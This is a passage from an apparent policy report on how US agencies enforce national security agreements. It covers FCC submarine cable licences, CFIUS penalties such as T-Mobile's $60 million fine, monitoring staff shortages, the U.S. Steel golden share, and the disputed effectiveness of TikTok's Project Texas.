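The FCC called Marlink its first enforcement case. That claim is doubtful, but it suggests that the commission had not already penalised Google or Meta. The companies may have complied fully, or they may have settled any breaches privately with the agencies. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the published terms show only what the agencies are entitled to check.

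### What the 2025 and 2026 rules changed

The FCC has since rewritten its rules on submarine cables twice. *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) targeted companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. It created a presumption against granting certain applications from them, according to *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. The presumption would probably have applied to PLDC in 2017 if the agencies were right about its parent. The rule changed much less for American applicants.

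The second rule, which the commission adopted in June 2026, matters more to companies like Google and Meta. Until then, every submarine cable application went to Team Telecom, according to the FCC. Now an applicant that certifies that it meets ten security standards is presumptively exempt from that review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes the standards in *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). Several resemble terms of the 2021 agreements. For example, the cable must not connect directly to one that lands in a foreign adversary country, and the company must report certain security incidents within 72 hours and accept continuing checks on its compliance. But the standards have no clear equivalent of the agencies' power to approve each person with unescorted access, or of the duty to be able to cut traffic within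 24 hours.

An applicant can meet the first standard by holding a cable licence that the FCC granted after 27 November 2020 on condition of a mitigation agreement, if it has gained no new shareholders with 10 per cent or more since its last review. The Pacific Light licence appears to qualify, so the agreements that Google and Meta signed in 2021 could help them avoid negotiating another one. This advantage is temporary, because from 2028 the licence must be no more than five years old. Team Telecom can still object to an exempt application, but only in narrow and compelling circumstances, and only if it has a credible concern specific to the applicant or the cable.

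The new rules add duties for existing licensees but do not change the 2021 agreements, which the parties can modify only in writing. The FCC (2026) set 25 September 2026 as the effective date but delayed many sections indefinitely, so it is too early to say how much individual negotiation the exemption will replace.

### The licence gave the government its hold

No foreign investor was buying control of Google or Meta, so CFIUS had no obvious way to act. The FCC traced the large individual shareholdings in the two licensees to Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, all US citizens. Google's agreement states that the company entered into it "solely as a condition to the Application". If the cable had not needed a licence, the agencies would have had to find another legal power or rely on persuasion.

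PLDC's presence explains much of what the agencies asked for. Under the agreements, the parties must try to agree on amendments if PLDC gives up its share. But the agencies have continued to negotiate with American companies over other cables. In July 2025 Team Telecom told the FCC (2025) that it had no objection to the Proa cable if Google and another company, Starfish, kept to a new national security agreement. That December the FCC (2025) let Meta start service on its Anjana cable under a provisional agreement while talks on final terms continued. The foreign partner in the Pacific Light case made the terms stricter, but the agencies could demand terms only because the cable needed a licence. An American company with no foreign investor and no need for a licence is outside both systems, which makes this model hard to apply to AI companies.

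The agreement gives the agencies power only over what the licence covers. It binds Google LLC, the main operating company, only where it expressly names that company, and its detailed controls apply to one cable and the equipment that serves it. The agencies did use that cable to influence Google's wider network, through the promise to pursue more connection points in Asia. But this promise is among the vaguest in the agreement, and its breach would be the hardest for officials to prove.

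## T-Mobile's $60 million penalty and CFIUS's enforcement record

CFIUS can fine a company that breaks a security agreement without relying on the FCC. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to protect sensitive data and for reporting some incidents late. That is almost twice the total of all the other penalties CFIUS has published.

CFIUS issued only two penalties from 1975 to the end of 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury, although by then it was monitoring almost 230 agreements. It has published seven more penalties since. But its agencies made half as many inspections in 2025 as in 2024, and the White House now wants fewer agreements that need continuing inspection.

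### How T-Mobile broke its agreement

T-Mobile US, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom, accepted its security agreement in 2018, when it was planning to merge with Sprint, another American mobile carrier. According to CFIUS's enforcement page, T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to "certain sensitive data" between August 2020 and June 2021, violating a material provision of the agreement. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any harm. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

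CFIUS has not said what the data was. According to Insurance Journal (2024), T-Mobile said that technical problems while it was integrating Sprint had affected "information shared from a small number of law enforcement information requests". Total Telecom's *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* adds that the data went to the wrong law enforcement agency by mistake. T-Mobile stressed that the data never left the law enforcement community and that nobody had acted maliciously. Such requests can reveal whom an agency is investigating, so a misdirected answer could do damage even if no foreign government ever saw it.

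T-Mobile said it had reported the problem "in a timely manner", but CFIUS found that some reports were late. Both accounts could be partly right if T-Mobile reported most incidents quickly and a few slowly. CFIUS's account deserves more weight because T-Mobile could have petitioned against the penalty after the first notice in 2023, and the finding of late reporting remained in the 2024 settlement.

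Neither account suggests that Deutsche Telekom sought or received the data. CFIUS wrote the agreement because of T-Mobile's foreign ownership, but by T-Mobile's account the breach was a fault that could occur when any two carriers combine their computer systems. The agreement still applied because T-Mobile had promised to prevent unauthorised access by anyone.

It is unclear whether T-Mobile had an outside monitor, since CFIUS does not mention one in its account. If there was one, the incidents still went on for about ten months and some reports reached the government late. If there was none, CFIUS was relying on T-Mobile to report its own failures and on whatever its agencies could find. A monitor would probably have helped more with the late reports than with the technical fault, since it could have compared T-Mobile's internal list of incidents with the reports the company had sent.

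The violations ended in June 2021, CFIUS issued its first notice of penalty in 2023, and the public learned of the settlement in August 2024. Officials told GAO that difficulty reaching consensus had delayed some cases, but CFIUS has not said whether that happened here.

CFIUS normally keeps company names confidential, and BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) noted that naming T-Mobile broke with past practice. CFIUS could name the company because T-Mobile had already disclosed its agreement publicly. The penalty was also unusually large, more than 340 times what Marlink paid the FCC, but it was probably well below the legal maximum. At the time, CFIUS could fine a company up to the value of the transaction, and a merger of two national carriers is worth far more than $60 million.

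### The other penalties

The Treasury's enforcement page listed eight penalties when it opened on 14 August 2024, according to a law firm's client alert, *CFIUS Shows Enforcement Teeth in Record T-Mobile Penalty* (Wholey, 2024). CFIUS now lists nine, and T-Mobile is the only party it names.

| Year | Penalty | What the party did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeatedly breached its agreement, for example by not establishing required security policies and not giving CFIUS adequate reports |
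| 2019 | $750,000 | Violated an interim order, for example by not restricting and adequately monitoring access to protected data |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missed the deadline for the foreign buyer to sell its interest in the American business |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Missed the same kind of deadline in another case |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website |
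| 2024 | $1.25 million | Made five material misstatements to CFIUS, and submitted forged documents and signatures |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Failed to keep its security oversight working after its majority shareholders removed every independent director |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed |

The $1.25 million case is the only one that did not involve a broken agreement or order. A foreign buyer misled CFIUS about where its money came from, CFIUS rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal. The penalty was the maximum the rules then allowed, $250,000 for each misstatement.

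The $8.5 million case exposed a weakness in the idea of a security director. The company's majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's government security committee defunct. Nobody could then do the oversight that the agreement had assigned to the director and the committee. The government can approve or reject a security director, but the shareholders elect the board, so they were able to remove the directors and CFIUS could respond only afterwards. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had passed intellectual property to outsiders.

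In the $18 million case, the agreement was supposed to keep certain assets in a subsidiary that the foreign buyer could not reach. The parties did not transfer the assets properly when the deal closed, so the buyer could have gained access to them. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and CFIUS may waive part of the fine once the sale and other remedies are complete. An inspector could have verified compliance with a single check of which company held the assets.

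Larger fines do not always correspond to greater danger. One company paid $990,000 over a missing notice on a website, while two others paid $100,000 and $200,000 for missing CFIUS's deadlines to remove a foreign owner. CFIUS's reasons explain much of the difference. The company with the website had no compliance procedures or training, its managers were involved, and it did not report itself. The other two had to find buyers during the COVID pandemic, and one was small and inexperienced. Under the Treasury's 2022 guidelines, CFIUS weighs a company's conduct and record as well as the harm. It also considers the resources the company devotes to compliance, including auditors and monitors, and the authority and independence of its security officer.

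CFIUS does not credit an outside monitor or auditor with discovering the breach in any of its nine accounts. The accounts are short and rarely explain how the government found out, so they don't rule out that a monitor or auditor did. Discovery is easiest to explain in the website case, because any official could have visited the site and seen that the notice was missing.

Future fines could be larger, because the rule that raised the maximum took effect only on 26 December 2024, according to law firm White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*. CFIUS has not published any penalty from after 2024.

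### Breaches that led to no fine

For less serious breaches, the monitoring agencies can send a Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal letter to notify the company that it has violated its obligations but that they will not pursue a penalty for now. CFIUS says it has generally sent these letters for first-time, inadvertent and limited violations that did not harm national security and were unlikely to. It can count an earlier letter against a company that commits another violation.

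Some of the published examples sound more serious than that description. One company did not keep protected information on a separate network, as its letter of assurance required. Another transferred assets to a company under the control of certain foreign persons, in violation of a CFIUS order. A third failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, which resembles the charge against T-Mobile. CFIUS says the mitigating factors in each case justified a letter. It may be right, but it has published none of the facts an outsider would need to compare these cases with the ones that led to fines.

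The list of fines also seems to be incomplete. According to White & Case, CFIUS reported four penalties in 2023 and five in 2024, but the enforcement page lists only seven for those two years. T-Mobile could account for one of the two missing penalties if CFIUS counted the first notice to the company in 2023 and the settlement in 2024, but that would still leave one that CFIUS has not described. Treasury officials told GAO that they may delay publication to protect the parties' identities, and in June 2023 they mentioned fines that they had imposed that year but not yet made public.

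This delay makes 2025 hard to judge. A&O Shearman observed that the monitoring agencies found instances of non-compliance that year but that CFIUS did not appear to have imposed any penalties. CFIUS may have imposed some that it has not yet published. The two formal determinations of non-compliance that it reported for 2025 concerned companies that had failed to make mandatory filings, not breaches of agreements.

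Nobody outside the government can calculate what share of companies comply with their agreements, and officials may not be able to either. They told GAO that they had struggled to count violations because agencies kept records differently and because an investigation could find that one self-reported violation was several, or none. CFIUS has since built a case management system for the whole committee, which should make counting easier. The law requires CFIUS to give Congress a general assessment of compliance each year. In its report for 2025, CFIUS wrote that many instances of non-compliance do not result in a penalty, but it did not say how many.

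### More agreements than the agencies could inspect

According to GAO, CFIUS was monitoring about five agreements at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. The number roughly quadrupled from 2012 to 2022. Treasury officials gave several reasons for the growth, including the 2007 law that gave CFIUS explicit power to set conditions, a growing number of filings since 2015, and the wider jurisdiction that took full effect in 2020. Most agreements have no end date, so few old ones ended as new ones were added.

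The five agencies that do most of the monitoring hired more people as the number of agreements grew, and four of them set up dedicated offices. Officials at three of the five still told GAO that they did not have enough staff. The Department of Energy sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field and left them to an agency with similar interests and more people. The Pentagon wanted to make one or two visits a year for each case but could not, and each of its officers had nearly twice the intended number of agreements.

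A shortage of agency staff can weaken an agreement in its first months, before any inspection. During this time the company nominates its security officer, writes its policies and hires any outside firm, and officials must review all of it. Pentagon officials said that agreements often give them a fixed period for this review, after which they may lose the chance to reject the company's proposals. An agency with a backlog could therefore be bound by a weak policy that it never properly read. Most violations also happen at this early stage.

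The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. GAO criticised it for basing the number on an estimate, without writing down what the new staff were for or telling the other agencies about the plan. Security clearances also slowed hiring. GAO agreed that the agencies needed more people but objected that the committee had no way of knowing how many would be enough.

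GAO made five recommendations in April 2024, and the Treasury agreed with all of them. GAO now lists three as implemented:

- The Treasury wrote down its objectives for its monitoring team in 2024, with a target number of cases for each person.
- The committee agreed on written procedures for changing and ending agreements, and will review each one every two years for possible termination.
- In May 2025 the Treasury told the agencies that they would meet twice a year to coordinate staffing, and the meetings began in June.

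The other two recommendations are open. GAO asked for a written process for enforcement decisions, which it treats as a priority, and an analysis of whether the Treasury has enough monitoring staff. By April 2025 the Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures and sent them to the other members for comment, but the committee had not agreed to them. GAO has published no later update, so the Treasury may have made progress since. Of the two, the unfinished enforcement process matters more for a case like T-Mobile's, because every member must consent to a fine.

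### What the 2025 figures show

CFIUS (2026) published its annual report for 2025 on 7 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, down from 242 at the end of 2024 and 246 at the end of 2023. The long rise that GAO described has stopped, at least for now.

Site visits fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but 2024 was the unusual year. The agencies made only 43 visits in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025). The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 must have prevented some visits, and the Treasury also cited considerable staff shortages. The shutdown lasted only about an eighth of the year, however, so it cannot explain a fall of half by itself. With 234 agreements, 40 visits a year allow roughly one visit to each company every six years.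 Some agreements need no visit, but this is still far less often than the yearly visits Treasury officials thought generally right.

Summaries of the report disagree on the number of new agreements because they count different things. Fifteen is the number of notices filed in 2025 that CFIUS cleared after the parties accepted an agreement. Twenty-five, or about 12 per cent of notices, is the number on which CFIUS placed any kind of condition. CFIUS does not show how it reached 25, but these figures from its report add up to it:

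- 15 deals that it cleared with an agreement
- 2 deals that the parties abandoned, with an agreement to deal with the remaining risk
- 5 deals that the parties abandoned, with conditions in a Treasury letter until they had fully withdrawn
- 2 deals on which it imposed temporary measures during its review
- 1 deal on which it negotiated temporary measures with the parties

The smaller number is the better guide to future monitoring, because conditions on an abandoned or pending deal usually end when the deal does. The running total supports this. CFIUS began 2025 with 242 agreements and conditions and terminated 23 of them, which would have left 219. It finished the year with 234, so new ones added 15 to the total. The same calculation for 2024, when it terminated 25, gives 21.

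CFIUS again placed measures on 25 notices in 2024, according to another National Law Review article, but fewer of these were lasting agreements and more were temporary measures or conditions on deals that failed.

Most of the decline in the share of notices cleared with agreements happened in 2024, the last year of the Biden administration, before the current White House had announced its policy on these agreements. CFIUS cleared 35 notices with agreements in 2023, or about 21 per cent of that year's distinct notices, according to JD Supra's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2023 Highlights*. The National Law Review puts the share at 9.6 per cent in 2024 and about 7 per cent in 2025, but these two figures are not comparable because the 2025 one includes deals that parties filed more than once. Without the 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled during 2025, that year's share is nearly 9 per cent.

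### The objection to agreements without an end

The White House issued the America First Investment Policy on 21 February 2025, objecting that security agreements create "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations" (quoted by A&O Shearman). The policy aims to reduce the burden on companies and make the government more efficient. The law firm Covington's *Overview and Key Takeaways from CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the intended replacement for these agreements as simpler and more categorical ways of dealing with risk.

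There is a strong case for ending outdated agreements, whatever the administration's wider views on regulation, and the law already requires officials to do so. Each outdated agreement left in force takes up staff who could be inspecting another company, and the company bound by it must keep paying for security officers and any outside monitor. At the end of 2022, almost half of the agreements the Pentagon monitored were meant to keep the government supplied with a product. Many of these become pointless when the Pentagon stops buying the product, which officials can check in their own records.

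CFIUS has been slow to act on the argument. It ended two fewer agreements and conditions in 2025 than in 2024, though it had only recently agreed to reviews every two years, which may raise that number. The measures it used in 2025 included security committees, annual reports, independent audits and limits on communication with the foreign owner, all of which can continue indefinitely.

The policy is harder to defend where a risk lasts as long as the ownership, as with the foreign-owned firm that holds health records. TikTok, a video app with a Chinese parent company, presented the same kind of risk. If CFIUS refused open-ended agreements in such cases, it would have to block the deal or clear it with weaker protection. Blocking more of these deals would be a coherent policy, but an investor willing to pay for a monitor might not find a block less burdensome.

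An expiry date that officials can extend would be a reasonable compromise. GAO describes one agreement with such a clause. The Department of Homeland Security amended that agreement to renew only the measures for risks that still concerned it. With an extendable expiry date, officials must justify the measures again for each new term, and the company knows when they will do so. However, an overworked agency could let a necessary protection lapse, and staff shortages already make the current system unreliable.

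### U.S. Steel's golden share

In January 2025, President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a golden share. This single share lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or moving production and jobs abroad. CFIUS reported that in 2025 it adopted one agreement after a new review of a deal that was filed in 2024 and prohibited by presidential order in 2025. It did not name the companies, but the dates fit U.S. Steel.

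A monitor reports what a company has done, usually after the event. With a golden share, the company must get the government's consent first, and acting without it breaches the company's own governing rules as well as its promise to the government. This suits a steel company well. The government's main fear was that a foreign owner would reduce American production. Workers, suppliers and local newspapers would notice immediately if a steelworks closed, so officials would not need an outside firm to tell them.

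A golden share would have done little about T-Mobile's violations. The company's board never voted to send data to the wrong place, so the President would have had no decision to veto. Nor would a golden share stop an employee from secretly copying a database. It can replace monitoring for promises about production and location, which were already the easiest to check, but it gives the government no new information about who has access to a computer system.

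The golden share also fits awkwardly with the February 2025 policy. The veto has no natural end, although it requires little paperwork from the company. It also gives the President wide discretion, since the line between protecting the steel supply and protecting jobs in a particular town is not obvious. A foreign buyer can read the terms of an ordinary agreement and estimate the cost of keeping them, but with a golden share it has to guess how this President and later ones will use the veto.

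## Project Texas in operation, and why officials, reporters and courts doubted it

TikTok spent more than $2 billion carrying out parts of a security agreement that the US government never signed. The video app has about 170 million monthly users in the United States, and its parent company, ByteDance, was founded in China and has large operations there. TikTok's 2022 draft agreement would have let ByteDance keep the app on two main conditions. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would control Americans' data, and the American technology company Oracle would host the service and inspect its code. TikTok called the plan Project Texas and started it before the government had answered.

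On 6 March 2023 officials told TikTok that the draft agreement did not deal with the risk and that ByteDance would have to sell the American business. TikTok kept building Project Texas, and by 2024 much of it was running, but nobody was monitoring it on the government's behalf. That April Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued in court that its plan made a ban unnecessary. Two courts upheld the law, and neither decided whether the monitoring would have worked.

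### What TikTok built without an agreement

Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations, described the work in a June 2024 court declaration, included in volume 1 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). USDS had more than 2,000 employees, who worked in separate offices from other TikTok and ByteDance staff. Every American user's app ran in Oracle's cloud. Only USDS staff could enter that environment, except for people USDS admitted for limited purposes such as legal and compliance work. USDS and Oracle reviewed updates to the American app written by engineers elsewhere in the group, and USDS installed them. USDS also ran the recommendation engine, the software that chooses which videos each person sees, and approved requests to promote particular videos.

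Presser was more cautious on some points. He wrote that TikTok had "taken steps" to store protected data with Oracle, which does not mean that all of it was there. Protected data was the draft agreement's term for the American user data it restricted. He also wrote that Oracle had "full access to review" the source code at centres in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia, but he did not say how much of it Oracle had reviewed.

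A month earlier, Perault (2024), in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, had listed work that was still unfinished. Matt Perault then ran a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina, which receives money from TikTok among other companies. He relied entirely on a briefing by the two managers who ran USDS, and he warned that a judge might find their account inaccurate. The briefing is most credible where the managers admitted gaps, because they had little reason to invent them:

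- USDS had no independent board. TikTok had nominated directors, but the government had not approved them.
- USDS did not yet have a complete human resources department of its own.
- Oracle had not finished the "sandbox", an extra layer around the app that would help it monitor what the app did.
- TikTok had not deleted all the older American data from servers abroad.

The managers also told Perault that USDS staff did all the training of TikTok's algorithms on protected American data inside Oracle's environment. Staff elsewhere in the world could still help moderate public videos. The managers conceded that the design probably made the app perform worse. That concession and the $2 billion suggest that TikTok was making a serious effort and not just a public relations gesture, but they don't show that the system kept its parent company out.

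### The checks that never started

TikTok had planned for six outside bodies to check its compliance. Perault reported how far each had got by May 2024.

| Outside body | Task | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Host the service, watch data flows and inspect code | Working |
| Source code inspector | Inspect the code independently of Oracle | Planned; TikTok had not publicly named the three firms it meant to use |
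| Data deletion auditor | Confirm that TikTok had deleted older American data from its own servers | Hired, but had not finished |
| Cybersecurity auditor | Audit the American platform once | Hired; had completed a first assessment |
| Third-party monitor | Follow compliance with the agreement | Not in place |
| Third-party auditor | Assess compliance each year if CFIUS asked | Not in place |

The two missing bodies were the ones meant solely to check compliance with the agreement. TikTok said a monitor could not check compliance with an agreement that did not exist. This is partly reasonable, since the government would have had to approve the monitor and receive its reports. But TikTok had already hired other auditors without a signed agreement, and it could have paid an outside firm to test its public promises and publish the results. Perault suggested two candidates, one of them Citizen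 Lab, a University of Toronto research group that had already studied TikTok's code. TikTok said it was considering more auditors but had not decided.

Under the draft agreement, Oracle would have reported regularly to the government on USDS's compliance. Because the agreement was unsigned, no official had agreed to receive those reports, so there was no set procedure for what Oracle should do if it found something suspicious. According to TikTok, Oracle could already shut the app down for American users by cutting off all data flows. The government, however, had no contractual right to order it to do so.

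The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could still punish TikTok for deceiving the public about Project Texas. That gave TikTok some reason to be truthful, but it did not give anyone a way to check whether it was.

### What reporters and insiders described

In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that workers had shared American data with ByteDance colleagues outside the approved channels. Former employees have told reporters that the separation from ByteDance was largely cosmetic. These accounts matter because Project Texas depended on staff using the approved channels. They are also hard to assess, since former employees can describe only the period before they left, and much of the project was unfinished in 2022 and 2023. In June 2024, TikTok relied in court on Presser's statement that only USDS staff could reach the protected environment without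 special authorisation.

David Newman, the government's main witness and the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, relied on other press reports. In a July 2024 declaration, included in the second volume of the appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), he cited a December 2022 Forbes report that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses, which identify internet connections and can reveal rough locations. USDS had existed since May 2022, so Newman took the episode as a sign that ByteDance's staff still had significant access to USDS's operations. He also cited recordings of ByteDance meetings that Forbes had obtained, which he thought showed that ByteDance kept considerable control over USDS.

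Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, answered that TikTok had not fully put the agreement's protections in place because the government had never signed it. That is a fair reply to any claim that the agreement had failed. But ByteDance was then trying to persuade the government to trust it and had good reason to be careful, so the tracking of journalists is reasonable evidence about its internal discipline, even though it dismissed the people involved.

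Newman also said that people who knew TikTok's operations had told law enforcement officers in interviews that TikTok employees had sent one another significant amounts of restricted American data on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system. Lark's servers were in China, so ByteDance staff there could access the data. TikTok had started a project in about 2022 to find and remove such data. The interviewees also said that, at least as of 2022, Lark contained tools for collecting information on users in bulk, one of which could select people by their views on gun control, abortion or religion.

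The Lark account is more specific than the press reports Newman cited, but the public declaration gives only his summary. He did not name the interviewees or quote them at length, and he dated much of the conduct to 2022 or earlier. He also said that during the negotiations ByteDance had wanted USDS employees to keep using some of its products, including Lark. If so, the company proposed to keep a channel through which, according to the interviewees, data had already leaked.

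Pirate Wires, an online publication, looked instead at ByteDance's job advertisements. It found American engineers working on payments, networks and login systems that served both TikTok and other ByteDance products, and asked whether such work would qualify for the exceptions that Project Texas made to its rules on American data. A TikTok spokeswoman replied that only vetted USDS employees would have access to TikTok's data in Oracle's cloud. Oracle did not respond. The advertisements are weak evidence of a leak because they do not show what data an engineer can open. But the question about the exceptions was a good one, and the government later pressed it too.

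### Whether anyone could review the code

Newman's declaration sets out the government's case against the draft agreement. Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and by then ran a cybersecurity company, replied in August 2024 at the request of TikTok's lawyers. He had not seen the classified parts of Newman's declaration, which the government blacked out in the public version and which included several paragraphs on how well anyone could detect violations. He assumed that the threat from China was high and asked whether the agreement would contain it "if implemented as written".

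Newman wrote that ByteDance had put the source code at 2 billion lines in 2022, against about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if none of it changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly. Newman concluded that a perfect review was impossible.

Simkins objected to Newman's comparison because Windows and Zoom run on people's own devices, while the 2 billion lines also included everything on TikTok's servers. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. He noted that press reports had put Google's code at 2 billion lines almost ten years earlier. He is right that the comparison was unfair, but reviewing the app alone would not have been enough, because the government worried most about the recommendation engine and the stored data, which are on the servers.

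His account of how reviewers work is more persuasive. Automated tools scan a large system for known weaknesses, and other tools compare any freely available code in it with the published originals, so reviewers can concentrate on selected parts instead of reading everything. After the first review, they need only examine what has changed. They also run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaves. Under the draft, a separate inspector would have checked the whole process, and the government could have demanded further tests at any time.

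This largely answers the objection about size, since no large company's software could meet Newman's standard of a perfect review of every line. But Simkins also relied on a draft term that committed Oracle to finishing the first review within 180 days, and in his discussion of code review he did not explain how this fitted with Oracle's estimate of three years. Reviewing 2 billion lines in 180 days means about 11 million lines a day, and even over three years it means nearly 2 million. Software would have to do most of the work at either speed, so the main question is how much less thorough the faster review would be.

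A review that catches ordinary security flaws might still miss a deliberate one, because a skilled engineer can make a hidden weakness look like a mistake. Neither man's argument about the size of the code shows how often Oracle would catch such a weakness.

### Influence that a code review would not reveal

Newman also argued that China could influence what Americans saw without changing the code. TikTok employees can promote a video by hand, a practice called "heating", and viewers cannot tell when they do. A company may do this to advertise a concert, but it could also do it to spread a message for a government. He gave the example of a country invading an American ally. Videos criticising the alliance might appear because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because Beijing had asked for them, and viewers would see the same thing in each case.

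Kevin Vorndran, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, made the same point in his declaration in the Supreme Court appendix. He wrote that the FBI would find it difficult to tell whether people saw particular videos because of a legitimate commercial choice or a covert instruction.

Simkins replied that heating would leave records because each promotion campaign has an identifying number. USDS would have to approve the campaign before Americans saw the videos, so ByteDance would have to get any propaganda past American staff. Oracle and the third-party monitor would compare the software and data with TikTok's written policies and report any material inconsistency to the USDS board. The board, Oracle or the government could order an audit at any time.

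This is a strong reply on heating only if the written policies are precise. Presser wrote that TikTok approved promotions that supported diverse, high-quality content and its business aims. A reviewer could hardly prove that a well-made political video broke a rule like that. Presser also said that promotion affected less than 1 per cent of US video views. But he reported that American users watched foreign videos more than 2.7 trillion times in 2023, more than a quarter of their viewing, which implies a total of roughly 10 trillion views. Less than 1 per cent of that could still be tens of billions of views a year.

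Simkins had less to say about what the recommendation engine would recommend. USDS would train the engine in the United States and run it in Oracle's cloud, and ByteDance would have no technical access to feed it data. These terms would make sudden interference difficult, but ByteDance engineers, including some in China, would continue to write the underlying code. Simkins wrote that reviewers would not necessarily examine how the algorithm made its decisions, and that their purpose was to stop anyone from covertly manipulating it after USDS installed it. A slight bias that ByteDance built in from the start might pass such a review.

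An outsider can try to detect bias by looking at what people see. Some members of Congress did this after the Hamas attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023, and claimed that TikTok was promoting pro-Palestinian videos. According to one widely quoted figure, videos with a pro-Palestinian hashtag had ten times as many views as those with a pro-Israeli one.

Steven Weber, another of TikTok's expert witnesses, showed in his declaration that this figure counted views worldwide and as far back as 2020. In the month after the attacks, American users posted only slightly more videos with pro-Palestinian hashtags than with pro-Israel ones, and the two groups of videos got about the same number of views. He added that TikTok's users were younger than those of other platforms, and that younger Americans were less supportive of Israel in polls.

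Weber's analysis shows that the ten-to-one figure is not evidence of manipulation. It does not rule out manipulation, and he acknowledged that hashtags are an unreliable guide to a video's subject. It also illustrates Newman's difficulty, because even with public data and an obvious controversy, nobody could distinguish a company's manipulation from its users' tastes.

### Data that could still reach China

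Newman objected mainly that the draft allowed American data to keep flowing to ByteDance. He wrote that protected data would go to China at regular intervals to help engineers update the code, including data from video creators, business figures and engineering data. Users could choose to have their data treated as "excepted", which would remove the protection. ByteDance could also ask for protected data under "Limited Access Protocols" for matters such as lawsuits, suicide attempts, fraud and foreign influence campaigns. Oracle and the auditors would see data leaving but could not tell whether a transfer was honest.

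Simkins said that much of this misread the draft, and he cited section numbers for his version:

- The draft barred ByteDance from having protected data, for writing code or for any other purpose, apart from the limited protocols.
- Users could not simply choose to have their data excepted.
- Anonymised data about individual users would count as protected and would stay in the United States.
- The government would approve the written protocols in advance. ByteDance could not then take data for itself, since USDS would release it case by case.
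- Oracle could block any unexpected connection at its sole discretion.

Simkins's argument is stronger than Newman's on these points. Newman described the flows in general terms, mostly without citing the clauses that allowed them. He also spent several paragraphs on how easily researchers can identify people in anonymised data, citing a 2019 study which concluded that 15 facts about a person would be enough to identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. This is a serious problem for anonymised data in general, but it matters much less here if the draft kept such data in the United States, as Simkins said.

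The government's concern remains, however, because some data had to leave the United States for the app to work. TikTok's managers had told Perault that information crosses the border when a foreigner likes an American's video or an American sends a message abroad, and that CFIUS had accepted this. Simkins was asking whether the agreement classed information as protected, while Newman was asking whether that information would help an intelligence service. Records of which Americans exchange messages with people abroad could be useful to a spy even if the agreement allowed TikTok to send them.

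The draft also allowed TikTok to send usernames and phone numbers abroad to direct users to the right version of the service, but only after "hashing" them, which turns each one into a string of characters from which it is very hard to recover the original. Simkins wrote that reversing a hash without the cryptographic key was exceptionally difficult, even for a government. That is true of a well-designed system, but the protection depends on who holds the key, because there are few enough phone numbers that anyone with the key could use a computer to hash them all and look for a match. ByteDance's systems abroad might also need the key if they had to recognise American users by the same hashes.

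### Whether USDS could refuse ByteDance

Newman wrote that Chinese agents would not fear American fines or prosecutions, and that USDS staff in the United States "would not resist demands to comply" with pressure from the Chinese government. TikTok's American company would still wholly own USDS, and ByteDance had told officials that it expected the two to meet often. Newman understood that audits of USDS were still done in China in 2024. Chinese security laws require companies to help the state and keep its requests secret, so an employee might not know where an instruction came from.

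Simkins pointed out that the draft borrowed its governance from the Pentagon's arrangements for foreign-owned contractors, and was stricter in one respect. Such contractors normally have at least one director who represents the foreign owner, but the USDS board would consist entirely of security directors who were approved by the government and owed their duty to the government. He disputed Newman's claim that the Pentagon uses these arrangements only with owners it trusts to care about profit. He wrote that the government had relied on them in scores of cases where intelligence reports about the foreign owner were negative. He added that meetings with the parent company were normal, and that the security directors were there to control them.

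The precedents help TikTok, but a foreign-owned defence contractor usually has its own products and can work for long periods without its owner. USDS, by contrast, would have depended on ByteDance's engineers for the software it ran and for every improvement to it. A board can refuse a suspicious update, but it would struggle to refuse updates for months while a competitor released new features.

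The case behind CFIUS's $8.5 million fine is another reason for caution, because it showed that shareholders can remove such directors. Newman's statement about USDS staff is also an assessment, and the public version of his declaration gives little direct evidence for it. More than 2,000 people worked at USDS, and some of them might well have resisted or reported a demand from Beijing. Without an approved board or a monitor, they would have had fewer people to report it to.

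### Resources, trust and the power to shut the app down

Newman wrote that checking compliance would take resources "far beyond what the U.S. government and Oracle possess". The monitoring agencies' staff shortages and infrequent site visits support his claim about the government. Vorndran said the FBI had no agents or analysts assigned to monitoring these agreements. The bureau checks names, helps with site visits and advises on drafts when another agency asks.

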